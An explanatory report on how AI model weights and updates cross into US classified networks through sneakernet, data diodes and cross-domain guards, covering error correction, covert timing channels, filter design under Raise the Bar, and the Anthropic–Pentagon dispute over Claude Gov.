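# Moving AI model weights and updates onto classified networks, and confirming that old versions are gone

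## Classified networks and how an AI model reaches them

A classified network is a computer network that a government reserves for information whose disclosure would harm national security, and keeps separate from the public internet. The US military now runs commercial AI models on such networks. The companies that make the models train them on their own unclassified machines, so someone has to move each new version across the boundary. The boundary is meant to keep secrets from leaking, but it also stops nearly everything else from getting out, so a developer may learn little about what happened to a model it sent in, including whether anyone deleted the old copy once the new one was running.

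### Levels, networks and cloud labels

US officials classify information at three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Officials can also restrict a file to a compartment, and then even a person with a Top Secret clearance cannot open it without being admitted to that compartment. Some unclassified information, such as export-controlled engineering data, is also sensitive and falls into a category called controlled unclassified information.

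The military keeps separate networks for different classification levels. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, SIPRNet carries Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a set of Pentagon briefing slides, gives all three as examples of a security domain, meaning a system that runs at a single security level under one policy and one administrator. The security level covers classification, which allies may see the material, and who may pass it on, so the Secret networks that the United States shares with coalition partners are separate domains from SIPRNet. A model that has crossed into SIPRNet needs a second crossing to reach JWICS.

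For any two connected domains, the less classified is the low side and the more classified is the high side. SIPRNet is therefore the high side when connected to NIPRNet and the low side when connected to JWICS.

The Pentagon also grades commercial cloud services by Impact Level, based on the data they may hold. Impact Level 5 is the top of the unclassified range. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit by the AI company Anthropic, puts Levels 4 and 5 among the highest cloud certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Impact Level 6 covers storage and processing up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), so moving from Level 5 to Level 6 means moving onto a classified network.

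Impact Level 7 is less clearly defined. Breaking Defense (2026) calls the term semi-official, and Federal News Network describes it only as "highly restricted data", so it seems unsafe to assume it means the same as Top Secret.

People often describe all these classified systems as "air-gapped". Strictly, the word means that two systems have no physical connection, so data passes between them only when a person carries it. People also use it loosely for any network with no route to the public internet, including cloud regions that take in files through a permanent one-way link. A courier has to carry a model on a drive to a strictly air-gapped network, while a loosely air-gapped one may accept updates over a cable at any hour.

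### Why data may go up but not down

The rule behind these arrangements dates from 1973, when David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation wrote a mathematical model of military secrecy for the US Air Force. The Bell–LaPadula model gives every person, program and file a level. A program may not read a file above its own level ("no read up") or write to a file below its own level ("no write down"). The write rule prevents a careless user, or a malicious program running with that user's rights, from copying Secret text into an unclassified file.

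Together, the conditions ensure that information stays at the same level or moves to a higher one, whatever the program does. If a program *s* reads file A and then writes to file B, the read condition requires L(A) ≤ L(*s*) and the write condition requires L(*s*) ≤ L(B), where L is the level, so L(A) ≤ L(B).

An agency with Secret material cannot send its questions to the developer's servers, as a commercial customer would, because sending a prompt that contains Secret text would move that text to a network with a lower classification. The model therefore has to be installed on the classified network where the data is held.

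The rule also explains why a reply is hard to get. It is based on a file's label rather than its contents, so a harmless one-line log from a Secret machine counts as Secret until someone with authority decides otherwise. In *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, an Army study held by the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), Arnold (2016) explains that a designated security officer must review hand-carried files before they can move to a less classified network. Arnold adds, on anecdotal evidence, that these officers tend to be cautious and block material that might well be unclassified. A message reading "old model deleted" would need the same review.

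Bell and LaPadula's model protects only secrecy, so it does not stop a harmful file from moving up to a more classified network. A few years later, Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed their rules to protect integrity. Under his model, a trusted system should not accept data from a less trusted one. If the more classified network is also the more trusted one, following both models strictly would forbid all traffic between the two. In practice, networks allow data to move up but check it on the way.

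The two directions therefore carry different dangers. A low-to-high transfer mainly threatens the integrity of the high side, since a corrupted or malicious file could damage the system or change how it behaves. Anything that comes back threatens secrecy. Adam's slides cover both dangers, with filters that remove malicious content and reduce data spills (the escape of information into a domain that should not hold it). A malicious file could also collect secrets on the high side, but getting them out would require a return path, meaning any route by which information travels from the high side back to the low side. This is a good part of why security officials are so reluctant to open one, even for a developer with an innocent question.

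### The three routes in outline

Arnold's study began because new battlefield software on classified networks needed logistics data held on unclassified Army networks. Arnold searched the literature and found three methods for transferring it.

The simplest method is to copy the data to a disc or drive on the low side, carry it to a high-side machine and load it there. Soldiers and engineers call this "sneaker net" or the "swivel chair". Arnold considered it slow, insecure and prone to human error, but found that it was often the standard method.

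A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction, so nobody has to carry the data across by hand. A common design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at the lower-security end and only a receiver at the higher-security end, so the higher-security end has no way to send a signal back.

A guard is a combination of hardware and software that inspects each item against rules and passes or blocks it. Guards are one type of cross-domain solution, an approved system that controls the movement of data between security domains. Engineers can build a guard to pass data to a more classified network, to a less classified one, or both ways. They can also combine the routes, for instance by putting inspection on either side of a diode.

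Arnold preferred a guard for the Army's purpose, which required frequent updates and traffic in both directions. Where data only had to go up, as seems to be the case for a model delivery, a diode looked workable and was probably cheaper and easier to maintain. Equipment that can support a return path may not be authorized to use it. Radiant Mercury, a guard in wide military use, can pass data both ways, but Arnold found that the Army's Intelligence and Security Command appeared to have certified it only for the upward direction. The study is ten years old and dealt with logistics records, so it is a poor guide to today's products or to very large files. Adam's 2024 slides still divide the routes into one-way transfer systems, two-way transfer systems and removable media, and list fewer spills and infections among the reasons to stop using removable media.

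Adam also describes access solutions, the type of cross-domain solution with the most units in service. An access solution lets a person at a high-side desk operate a low-side computer without moving files. Keystrokes go down and screen images come up. An analyst could use it to consult an unclassified chatbot from a classified desk, but could not safely type anything secret into the chatbot, which rules out access solutions for most of the work a classified model is meant to do.

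### What crosses, and who handles it

A deployed language model has several parts. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, stored in one or more large files. They can't run without serving software, which loads them onto specialised chips, accepts prompts, runs the calculation and returns the answers. Configuration files hold the settings the software uses to run the model, such as the model's dimensions, the table that converts text into numbers, the maximum prompt length, and any standing instructions the model receives before the user's own. Many deployments also include safety classifiers, which are smaller models that score prompts or answers for signs of misuse and may block them.

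These parts can differ across the boundary. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a reduced set that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Claude's trained behaviour is in the weights, so it moves with them. Anthropic's usage policy is a contract, and none of the delivered files enforce it.

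Several parties share the work. The developer trains the model. The court found that Anthropic's role in deployment ended once it had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. A cloud provider or contractor runs the machines and the platform through which users access the model. It may also handle the transfer onto the classified network, since Adam notes that some cloud companies under government contract operate shared cross-domain services. The department buys the model, sets the terms of use, and tests each new model with the cloud providers before operational use.

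The last party is the authorizing official, the government official who accepts the risk of running a system or connecting it to another. Adam warns that a single cross-domain connection can require several authorizing officials, depending on which networks it joins. A developer may therefore have a signed contract and a finished model but still be waiting for an official it has never dealt with to accept a risk for a network it cannot see.

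### Claude Gov and the models that followed it

Claude Gov is the best-documented case. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude was approved for cloud work at Impact Levels 4 and 5, and in July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The court treated these facts as undisputed. Many rest on declarations that Anthropic filed, but the government did not contest them, although it had strong reason to.

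This record is public because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped all its restrictions except those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Formal notice followed on March 4. Hegseth had made separate designations under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its appeal brief, and each went to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the § 3252 designation and the related orders on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on all but a few claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against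 the company for its public statements. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation on September 25 by two votes to one, so for now only that designation remains in effect. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to designate a supplier that refused those two uses. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that the court would probably grant one.

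Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In May 2026 the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the War Department since September 2025, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements alone don't show that the companies' models are running on those networks, and Breaking Defense reported at the time that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts.

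Better evidence came in September, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including everything on the Maven Smart System, a military intelligence platform that Palantir supplies. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him comparing Maven users' experiences with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. ChatGPT and Grok are therefore the replacements supported by a public official's statements. It is less clear whether Google's Gemini runs on classified networks. It has long been available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified chatbot portal, where ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. But a model's presence on that portal is no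 evidence that it also runs on SIPRNet or JWICS.

The newer arrangements may also give the developer a larger part than Anthropic had. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI's own description of its contract, the models run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, OpenAI operates its own safety software around them, and OpenAI employees with security clearances stay "in the loop". A cleared employee could see things on the high side that will never reach the company's servers, though the flow rule still governs what that employee may tell colleagues who lack a clearance.

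## How a data diode carries a file with no reply

A data diode link has a computer at each end and one-way hardware between them. The computer on the low side splits the file into small packets and sends them, and the computer on the high side puts them back together. Engineers call both computers proxies because each stands in for a machine on the far side that nobody can reach directly. Nothing comes back to the sending proxy, so it cannot detect that a packet is missing, or even that the receiving proxy is switched off.

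### The path of a file

Lidi, an open-source diode program from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, follows the usual pattern. According to ANSSI's *Command line parameters*, a low-side machine sends data to the sending proxy over an ordinary network connection. The proxy splits the data into blocks and the blocks into packets, then adds spare packets for repairs. An optical transmitter turns the packets into pulses of light, which travel along a fibre to an optical receiver on the high side. The receiving proxy sorts the packets, uses the spares to reconstruct any missing ones, and sends the rebuilt data to a high-side machine over a second ordinary connection.

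Commercial products hide most of this. *Air-Gapped Network*, Dave's master's thesis from the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences, describes a diode that comes as two rack-mounted units. The low-side unit fetches files from a folder on a file server, and the high-side unit uploads them to a folder on a high-side server. Administrators manage both units from the high side.

The one-way part can be very simple. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a working diode built for about $70, while some commercial ones cost more than $100,000. It uses two off-the-shelf converters that link copper network cable to optical fibre, each with one port that emits light and one that detects it. A fibre runs from the low side's emitting port to the high side's detecting port, and electrical tape covers the high side's emitting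 port.

The low-side converter then would not work without incoming light, because network equipment normally checks for a connected device before it transmits. Story and den Besten solved this with a splitter that feeds some of the converter's own light back into its detecting port. A purpose-built diode can leave out the low-side detector. In both designs, no light from the high side reaches the low side, even if an attacker takes over both computers. A firewall gives weaker protection because its one-way rule is software that an attacker might rewrite.

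### Why ordinary file transfer fails

Most internet file transfer relies on the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which needs traffic in both directions. The common transfer methods FTP and HTTP both run on TCP, so neither can cross a one-way link (Bortzmeyer, 2012, *RFC 6726*).

Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* specifies that the sender begins with a connection request and waits for a matching request from the other side. Once connected, the sender numbers the bytes it sends. The receiver replies with the number of the next byte it expects and the amount of data it has room for, and the sender retransmits anything that the receiver has not acknowledged. Over a diode, no answer to the connection request can arrive, so the sender never transmits any of the file.

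Diode software therefore uses the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which sends each packet separately, with no connection and no acknowledgement. A computer usually finds its neighbour's hardware address by sending a request, but the diode blocks the reply, so for some diode programs an administrator has to type the address in.

The receiver cannot query the sender either, so a description of the file has to travel with it. *FLUTE* (Paila, Walsh and colleagues, 2012), an internet standard for one-way file delivery, specifies a table that lists each file's name, type and size. The table can also include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The standard relies on error correction for reliability and gives the sender no way to verify that a file arrived.

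TCP still runs between the low-side machine and the sending proxy. The proxy acknowledges the data as it arrives, so the low-side machine may report a completed transfer when the file has only reached the proxy.

### Replacing packets that go missing

A sender that cannot find out which packets are missing has to send extra data in advance. This technique, forward error correction, also lets a DVD player read a scratched disc. Some slow links may not need it. *Grokya* (2016), a project on privacy in everyday computing devices, left it out after extensive tests at 115,200 baud produced no errors, but at that speed an 800 GB model would take about two years to send.

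Fast links lose some packets, and a large model takes many packets to send. An 800 GB model sent in packets that each carry 1,400 bytes of it needs about 571 million packets. If the link loses one packet in a million at random (an assumed rate, as real links vary widely), about 571 packets would go missing on average. The chance of losing none would be about 1 in 10²⁴⁸, so a single pass with no redundant data would almost certainly fail.

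The simplest remedy is to send everything twice, which doubles the traffic. A gap then appears only if both copies of the same packet are lost, and the chance of that is one in a trillion for each packet. Across 571 million packets, the chance of at least one gap is about 0.06%.

Error-correcting packets are far cheaper. The sending proxy takes 200 packets of the file and calculates 10 repair packets from them, each a mathematical combination of the originals. With a suitable code, any 200 of the resulting 210 packets are enough to reconstruct the block, so it doesn't matter which ones the link loses as long as it loses no more than 10. If *p* is the probability of losing a packet, and losses are independent of one another, the probability that a block fails is

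P(block fails) = Σ C(210, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)²¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 11 to *k* = 210,

where C(210, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* packets out of 210. With *p* at one in a million, the result is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The model fills about 2.9 million blocks, so the chance that any of them fails is about 2 × 10⁻⁴².

| Method | Data sent | Chance of a gap in the file |
|---|---|---|
| One plain pass | 800 GB | Practically certain |
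| Everything sent twice | 1,600 GB | About 0.06% |
| 10 repair packets for every 200 | 840 GB | About 2 × 10⁻⁴² |

Lidi uses a code called RaptorQ, which comes very close to this ideal. *RaptorQ Forward Error Correction Scheme for Object Delivery* (Luby, Shokrollahi and colleagues, 2011) specifies that the receiver can usually rebuild a block from as many packets as the block originally had, and occasionally needs slightly more. The sender can generate as many repair packets as needed.

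The standard limits the size of an object, its term for a unit of data that a sender encodes as a whole. An object can have at most 256 blocks of 56,403 pieces each. With pieces of 1,400 bytes, the maximum is about 20 GB, so an 800 GB model would have to cross as at least 40 separate objects. The commercial diode in Dave's thesis also limits each file to 20 GB, and Dave suggests splitting larger files and merging the parts on arrival.

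### Losses that come in bursts

The tiny probability in the last row of the table depends on packet losses being independent, and Story and den Besten found that they weren't. They sent terabytes of data through their diode in batches of one gigabit (125 MB) and recorded which packets were lost. The lost packets tended to be adjacent or close together.

On Linux, 99.99% of the losses happened inside the receiving computer, after the packets had crossed the fibre. Arriving packets wait in a small memory buffer until the receiving program collects them. If the program pauses, perhaps to write data to disk, the buffer overflows and the operating system discards whatever arrives next. Linux's default buffer of 213 kB fills in less than two milliseconds at one gigabit per second. The remaining losses, about one packet in 50 million, were also clustered and had no clear cause.

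Bursts are dangerous because they can concentrate losses in one block. The 10 repair packets in the worked example can repair 10 losses in a block but not 11, and at one gigabit per second 11 packets pass in about an eighth of a millisecond. One short burst can therefore make a block unrecoverable even if the other 2.9 million arrive intact, and the average loss rate does not show this risk.

Results for two existing programs fit this explanation. By default, the tested version of Lidi added 2% repair data to blocks of about 735 kB, or roughly 10 repair packets for every 500. About 0.7% of the one-gigabit transfers failed. Among the transfers with buffer overflows, the failed ones lost a median of 57 packets and the successful ones a median of 2.5. With 50% repair data, every transfer succeeded, although overflows were just as common. UDPcast, another open-source program, used 8 repair packets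 for every 128, a higher proportion than in the worked example, and failed in 0.2% to 3.4% of transfers.

Interleaving protects against bursts of packet loss without adding so much repair data. The sending proxy prepares, say, 100 blocks and sends the first packet of each, then the second packet of each, and so on. If 1,000 consecutive packets are lost, each block loses only 10, which the receiving proxy can repair. The largest unexplained loss that Story and den Besten recorded in a single transfer was 109 packets. If those were consecutive, no block would lose more than two. The receiving proxy needs about 29 MB of memory to hold 100 incomplete blocks, which is trivial for a modern server. Larger blocks have a similar effect, because a burst of a given length removes a smaller share of a larger block.

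Repeated packets also need to be spaced apart, because one burst of losses could remove both copies of a packet sent twice in a row. Story and den Besten's own program, pydiode, sends 100 packets and then the same 100 again, so it can survive up to 100 consecutive losses. It had no failures in any test that used this setting. Sending the whole file a second time puts the copies even further apart.

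Story and den Besten recommend preventing losses before trying to repair them. The receiving program should collect packets in one thread and write them to disk in another, so that a slow disk does not delay collection. Sending more slowly does not reliably prevent losses. When a single thread did both jobs, only 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second, compared with 99.6% at full speed.

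A larger buffer also greatly reduces failures. With a buffer of 8.4 MB instead of 213 kB, and no error correction, 4 of 120,000 transfers failed. That is about one failure for every 3.75 TB, so sending an 800 GB model once without error correction would fail perhaps one time in five. The assumed rate of one loss per million is therefore pessimistic for a well-tuned link. ANSSI's *Tweaking parameters* recommends a much larger buffer, of about 97.5 MB. Story and den Besten could not use one that large because they limited their tests of lidi to settings that need no administrator rights. Their failure rates for lidi are probably higher than those on a properly managed government link.

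Their perfect scores need some caution too. A setting that succeeded in all 10,000 trials carried only 1.25 TB in total, about one and a half times the size of the model in the example. Zero failures in 10,000 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, or about two failures per 800 GB. The tests also used small desktop computers, and because commercial vendors do not publish reliability figures, outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better.

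### Checking the file on arrival

Error correction makes a complete file very likely, and a hash lets the high side confirm that it has one. The sending proxy computes a hash of the original file and sends it with the file. The receiving proxy computes a hash of the rebuilt file and compares the two hashes. Pydiode uses SHA-256, a standard hash method, and puts the hash in the packets that mark the end of the transfer. It repeats these packets in case some are lost. If the hashes match, the two files are the same for all practical purposes. For a model in 40 pieces, a separate hash for each would let the operator see which piece had failed.

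This check catches accidental errors, but an attacker on the low side could defeat it by replacing both the file and its hash. A careful developer therefore also signs the file with a cryptographic key that the attacker does not have.

The result of the comparison stays on the high side, since the rule against writing down forbids sending even a one-word answer to the low side. The sending proxy stops after its last packet, whether or not the file arrived intact. In one of Story and den Besten's tests, UDPcast's receiving program apparently missed the first packet of a transfer and was still running hours later. It exited normally only after they ran the sender again by hand.

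An operator on the classified network can notice that the sender has failed, because Lidi's sending proxy transmits a short "heartbeat" message every five seconds by default and the receiving proxy logs a warning if none arrives for ten seconds. The developer's staff have no equivalent signal about the receiver.

The receiving proxy must also determine on its own when to stop waiting for a missing packet. Lidi's *Timers* explains that in a variant of lidi, the proxy waits one second by default, then tries to rebuild the block from the packets it has. If that fails, it also discards the rest of the session, according to Lidi's *Session*. A block lost early in an 800 GB session would waste almost the whole transfer, which is another reason to send a model in pieces.

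### Getting an answer some other way

The simplest workaround is to resend the file on a schedule. The receiving side keeps the pieces that passed their hash checks and takes the rest from the next pass. Suppose each of 40 pieces has a 1% chance of failing on any pass. All 40 would get through about 67% of the time with one pass and about 99.6% of the time with two. This again assumes independent failures, but a full disk or a crashed receiving program would spoil every pass until someone fixed it. The sender still has no confirmation that the file arrived.

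A person can supply the missing reply. An operator on the high side who sees that piece 17 failed can telephone the low-side team, or file a ticket on an unclassified system, to ask them to send it again. This is a narrow return path, and it depends on the operator being allowed to report the failure. It may be enough for a delivery that happens every few weeks, but it could not replace TCP, which expects acknowledgements throughout a transfer.

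An automatic acknowledgement channel is more convenient but more contentious. Dave built one into software that moves files both ways between an air-gapped network and a connected one, so a reverse route already existed. Every two minutes, a program collected the status of recent transfers on the receiving side and sent it back over that route as a log. The receiving side marked a transfer complete only after the file had passed a malware check and reached its destination folder. On a network with only an upward diode, someone would first have to get approval for a reverse route.

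Acknowledgements are a security risk because even one with no content can carry secrets in its timing. Kang and Moskowitz (1993) worked this out at the US Naval Research Laboratory in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*. An attacker might plant malicious software on both sides. The high-side program cannot write a message to the low side, but it can choose how long to wait before acknowledging each packet. A short delay stands for 0 and a delay twice as long stands for 1, so the low-side program can read the bits by timing the acknowledgements. Security engineers call this a covert timing channel.

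If the shortest possible delay is *t*, this two-symbol code carries about 0.69/*t* bits per second, and using many different delays raises the limit towards 1/*t*. If *t* is one millisecond, the two-symbol code could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than half a second.

Kang and Moskowitz's answer was the Pump, a device that sits between the two sides and holds messages in a buffer. The Pump acknowledges a message to the low side once the message is in the buffer, then delivers it to the high side separately, retrying until the high side accepts it. While the buffer has room, the high side cannot affect the timing the low side sees. Malicious software could still send a signal by deliberately letting the buffer fill, because each acknowledgement would then have to wait for the high side to remove a message. To counter this, the Pump adds random delays to its acknowledgements, which blur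 the signal but leave the average delay about the same.

The random delays reduce the leak but don't eliminate it, and Kang and Moskowitz called the channel "quasi-secure". Nearly two decades later, they were still modelling how well the Pump limits the leak, with Gorantla, Kadloor and others, in *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2012). The Pump also needs trusted software to ensure that only acknowledgements go down, whereas a diode guarantees one-way flow because its receiving side has no light source.

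The Pump seems not worth using for model deliveries. Error correction already gets the file across, so an acknowledgement would mainly help by reporting what happened to the file afterwards. The Pump's acknowledgement confirms only that the data has entered the Pump's own buffer, not that the high side rebuilt the file, that the hash matched or that anyone installed the model, let alone deleted the previous version. Someone on the high side could confirm all of these by phone.

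### Content passes unexamined

A diode controls only the direction of data. According to the Lidi documentation, the program does not interpret the data it carries, and the hardware only turns electrical signals into light and back. NCC Group's *The highest security for critical assets and data*, a sales page for the Fox DataDiode, advertises the product as a replacement for USB drives and discs. It also advertises a rating of EAL7+ under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but such a rating does not cover the files that pass through the device.

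Organizations that want inspection therefore have to add it. Dave placed the malware check after the diode, in a separate step that quarantines any file that fails. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* describes one-way hardware as a component of larger cross-domain solutions that also filter content. Without such a filter, a diode will deliver a sabotaged model unchanged, and the hashes will match.

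## How a cross-domain guard inspects and releases a file

Unlike a diode, a guard inspects the data that passes through it. It resembles a firewall but connects networks at different classification levels, whereas a firewall usually connects networks at the same level. Adam notes that a guard forwards no internet packets and allows only a few services, such as e-mail, messages and file transfer.

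### One file's path through a guard

Suppose a developer delivers a new model with an installation guide written in Microsoft Word, and a low-side operator sends the guide to a Secret network. Most guards take a file through roughly the same steps.

The low-side server connects to a protocol adapter, a program at the edge of the guard that handles one transfer method, such as HTTP. The adapter completes the transfer, keeps the file, and discards the network addresses and connection data that came with it. After the guard inspects the file, another adapter opens a new connection to a high-side server. An attacker who exploits a flaw in HTTP might take over the low-side adapter, but the malformed traffic itself goes no further.

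The guard then works out what type of file it has. An extension such as ".docx" is poor evidence because anyone can rename a file. Many formats begin with a characteristic sequence of bytes, which is better evidence but not always enough. A .docx file, for example, is a ZIP archive that holds the text, styles and pictures as separate files, so it begins with the same bytes as any other ZIP. The guard has to open the archive and look for the parts that only a Word document contains. A mistake here is serious because the file type determines which filters run next.

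Format validation compares the file with the specification for its type. A Word document stores its text as XML, a structured text format that a filter can check against a schema, which lists the permitted elements and values. Pictures and anything else nested inside the document go to their own filters. Limits on size and nesting depth protect against a "zip bomb", a small archive that expands until it fills the disk. Simple files allow much tighter rules. For a model's settings file, a rule might require the maximum prompt length to be a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000 and reject any field not on an approved list.

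A malware scanner then searches for known malicious code. It is weak against new malicious code, which is one reason many guards also rebuild the file. The guard extracts the text, headings and pictures and writes a new Word document from them. It leaves out macros (small programs inside a document), embedded objects and links to outside servers. It can also decode each picture into pixels and encode it again, which drops any extra data attached to it. Rebuilding removes all of this content whether or not the guard detects anything malicious in it.

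The rebuilt document has different bytes from the original, so its hash no longer matches and the developer's digital signature fails. The guard can check that signature before rebuilding the file and add its own afterwards, but high-side users then have to trust the guard instead of checking the developer's signature themselves. This method is poorly suited to programs and model weights, since a small change could stop a program from working or alter a model's behaviour.

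Last, the guard makes a policy decision based on the filter results and facts about the transfer, such as the sender, destination, classification label and file size. It releases the guide only if this sender may send Word documents to this network and every required filter ran and passed. A filter that crashes or times out counts as a failure. The high-side adapter delivers a file that passes, and a file that fails goes into quarantine, an isolated storage area where an administrator can examine or delete it.

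An audit log records the sender, the file's hash, the filter results, the decision and the name of anyone who approved it. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (DoD Instruction 8540.01, 2015) requires operators to manage a guard from the "controlling domain", the one that takes the greater risk. For a delivery to a Secret network, that is normally the Secret side. The log and the quarantined file are then probably on the classified network too, so the developer may learn that a file failed but not why.

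### Files that no rule covers

A guard rejects any file that its rules don't explicitly allow, even if nothing seems wrong with it. Adam describes a guard as opening doors that are normally closed.

A guard releases only the file formats that its operator has permitted, because nobody can list every dangerous file in advance. If someone forgets to permit a harmless format, the file is late, whereas a dangerous file missing from a list of prohibited ones would reach the classified network, and the operator may not notice. The guard also cannot check an unfamiliar format, because its filters cannot tell a valid file of that type from a damaged or malicious one.

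There is also an administrative reason. The owner of the information has to describe each flow before officials approve it. Under the Department of Defense policy, the description covers the data types and file extensions, the structure of the data, the direction of travel, the transfer protocol and the amount of traffic. Officials accept the risk of that flow only. If an operator let an unapproved format through, the guard would be running outside its authorization, and the operator's superiors would have to report this up the chain of command.

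The practical danger for an AI developer is that a change of format can block a transfer. A route that carried last month's model could reject this month's only because the developer now packages a settings file differently.

### Raise the Bar

US guards have to meet a set of security requirements called Raise the Bar. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for the security of US classified systems, issues them through its National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office. According to the office's web page, *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the requirements are meant for every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and every one that companies sell for export.

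The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) dates the current strategy to November 2017 and describes deficiencies in how earlier guards were developed, deployed and used. Green Hills Software, which sells software for secure systems, dates the first published standards to 2018. It says a January 2022 White House memorandum requires agencies to report their progress towards compliance and any lack of funds that prevents it.

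The newest version of the requirements named in public documents is 4.1, dated July 11, 2022. Adam cited it in February 2024 and the Army in April 2024. Adam says the requirements are updated annually, so there is probably a newer version. The NSA keeps the text on restricted government sites, so outsiders have to rely on briefings, vendors' descriptions and the public catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers some of the same topics in less depth.

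Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* refers to the design principles for filters as RAIN, which stands for redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable.

Redundancy means that more than one filter checks each type of data, so a second filter may catch a malicious file that the first one misses. If two filters each miss 1% of malicious files and their errors are independent, both miss the same file only 0.01% of the time. But false alarms become more common. If each filter wrongly rejects 1% of harmless files, the pair rejects almost 2%. The guard also has to check each file twice, and anyone adding a file type has to supply two filters for it.

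The filters also have to be independent, because two filters that share a flaw are not much better than one. The NIST control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms* defines independent filters as ones that use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. Its example is a pair of JPEG filters that use libraries from different vendors. If a bug in a shared library caused half of each filter's misses in the example above, about 0.5% of malicious files would get past both filters, 50 times as many as before. An attacker who knew about the bug could do far better by sending only files that exploit it.

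Independence is hardest to achieve when the file type is new. JPEG has several mature libraries, but a recent or specialized format may have only one, so someone has to write and maintain a second. The Department of Defense also suggests using different guard products at different boundaries, with one between unclassified and Secret networks and another between Secret and Top Secret. A model sent to JWICS through SIPRNet might therefore have to pass two unrelated sets of filters.

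Filters must always be invoked so that no check is skipped. A filter might crash, an overloaded guard might skip it, or an administrator might exempt a sender who seems trustworthy. *AC-4(28) Linear Filter Pipelines*, a NIST control listed on myctrl.tools, calls for filters in a single line, each passing the file to the next, because parallel filters for one type of data can let a file through before all of them have run.

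Running the filters in a single line makes each file take longer. If three filters take two, three and five seconds, a file needs ten seconds, compared with five if all three could work on it at once. When many files are waiting, the guard can still finish one every five seconds, since each filter can work on a different file. An operator cannot turn off the slowest filter for an afternoon, even for a developer with an urgent patch.

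In a non-bypassable design, the operating system lets each filter read only the output of the one before it and write only to the one after it, so an attacker who takes control of one filter cannot write straight to the high-side network. Open Security Architecture's *SC-46 Cross Domain Policy Enforcement*, a copy of another NIST control, warns against any logical path between the two network interfaces that would let data avoid the checks.

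Each stage of this line usually copies the file, which is quick for a Word document but could be slow for a file of hundreds of gigabytes. A filter for a new file type also has to fit into the existing line, so a separate checking tool can't run beside the guard and send its output straight to the high side.

Dividing the work among small filters also makes verification easier. Gehani and Ciocarlie (2012) explain in *Composing Cross-Domain Solutions* that one large filter grows rapidly more complex as it handles more kinds of content, which makes it harder to prove mathematically that the filter works as intended. They were writing about filters for traffic from high to low, but the problem seems much the same in the other direction.

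Owl Cyber Defense told customers to expect Raise the Bar to affect prices, performance and operating procedures, and to drive some vendors out of the market. Owl sells these products and has an interest in explaining high prices. But the first three effects follow from the design, because two different filters for every data type cost more to write, run and test than one.

### What it takes to add a file type

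Vendors present support for new file formats as a routine extension. Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* advertises a rules engine that can be extended to more formats. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* announcement describes a guard that already supports structured data such as XML and complex files such as PDFs and Microsoft Office documents.

Testing a new filter is often slow, even though programming it may be quick. The Department of Defense requires a certified laboratory to assess any new filter. If the guard has already passed an assessment, the laboratory tests only the security controls that the change affects. Adam lists several tests of different scope, including a full assessment, a "delta" assessment of everything that has changed since the last assessment, and a separate test for rule sets.

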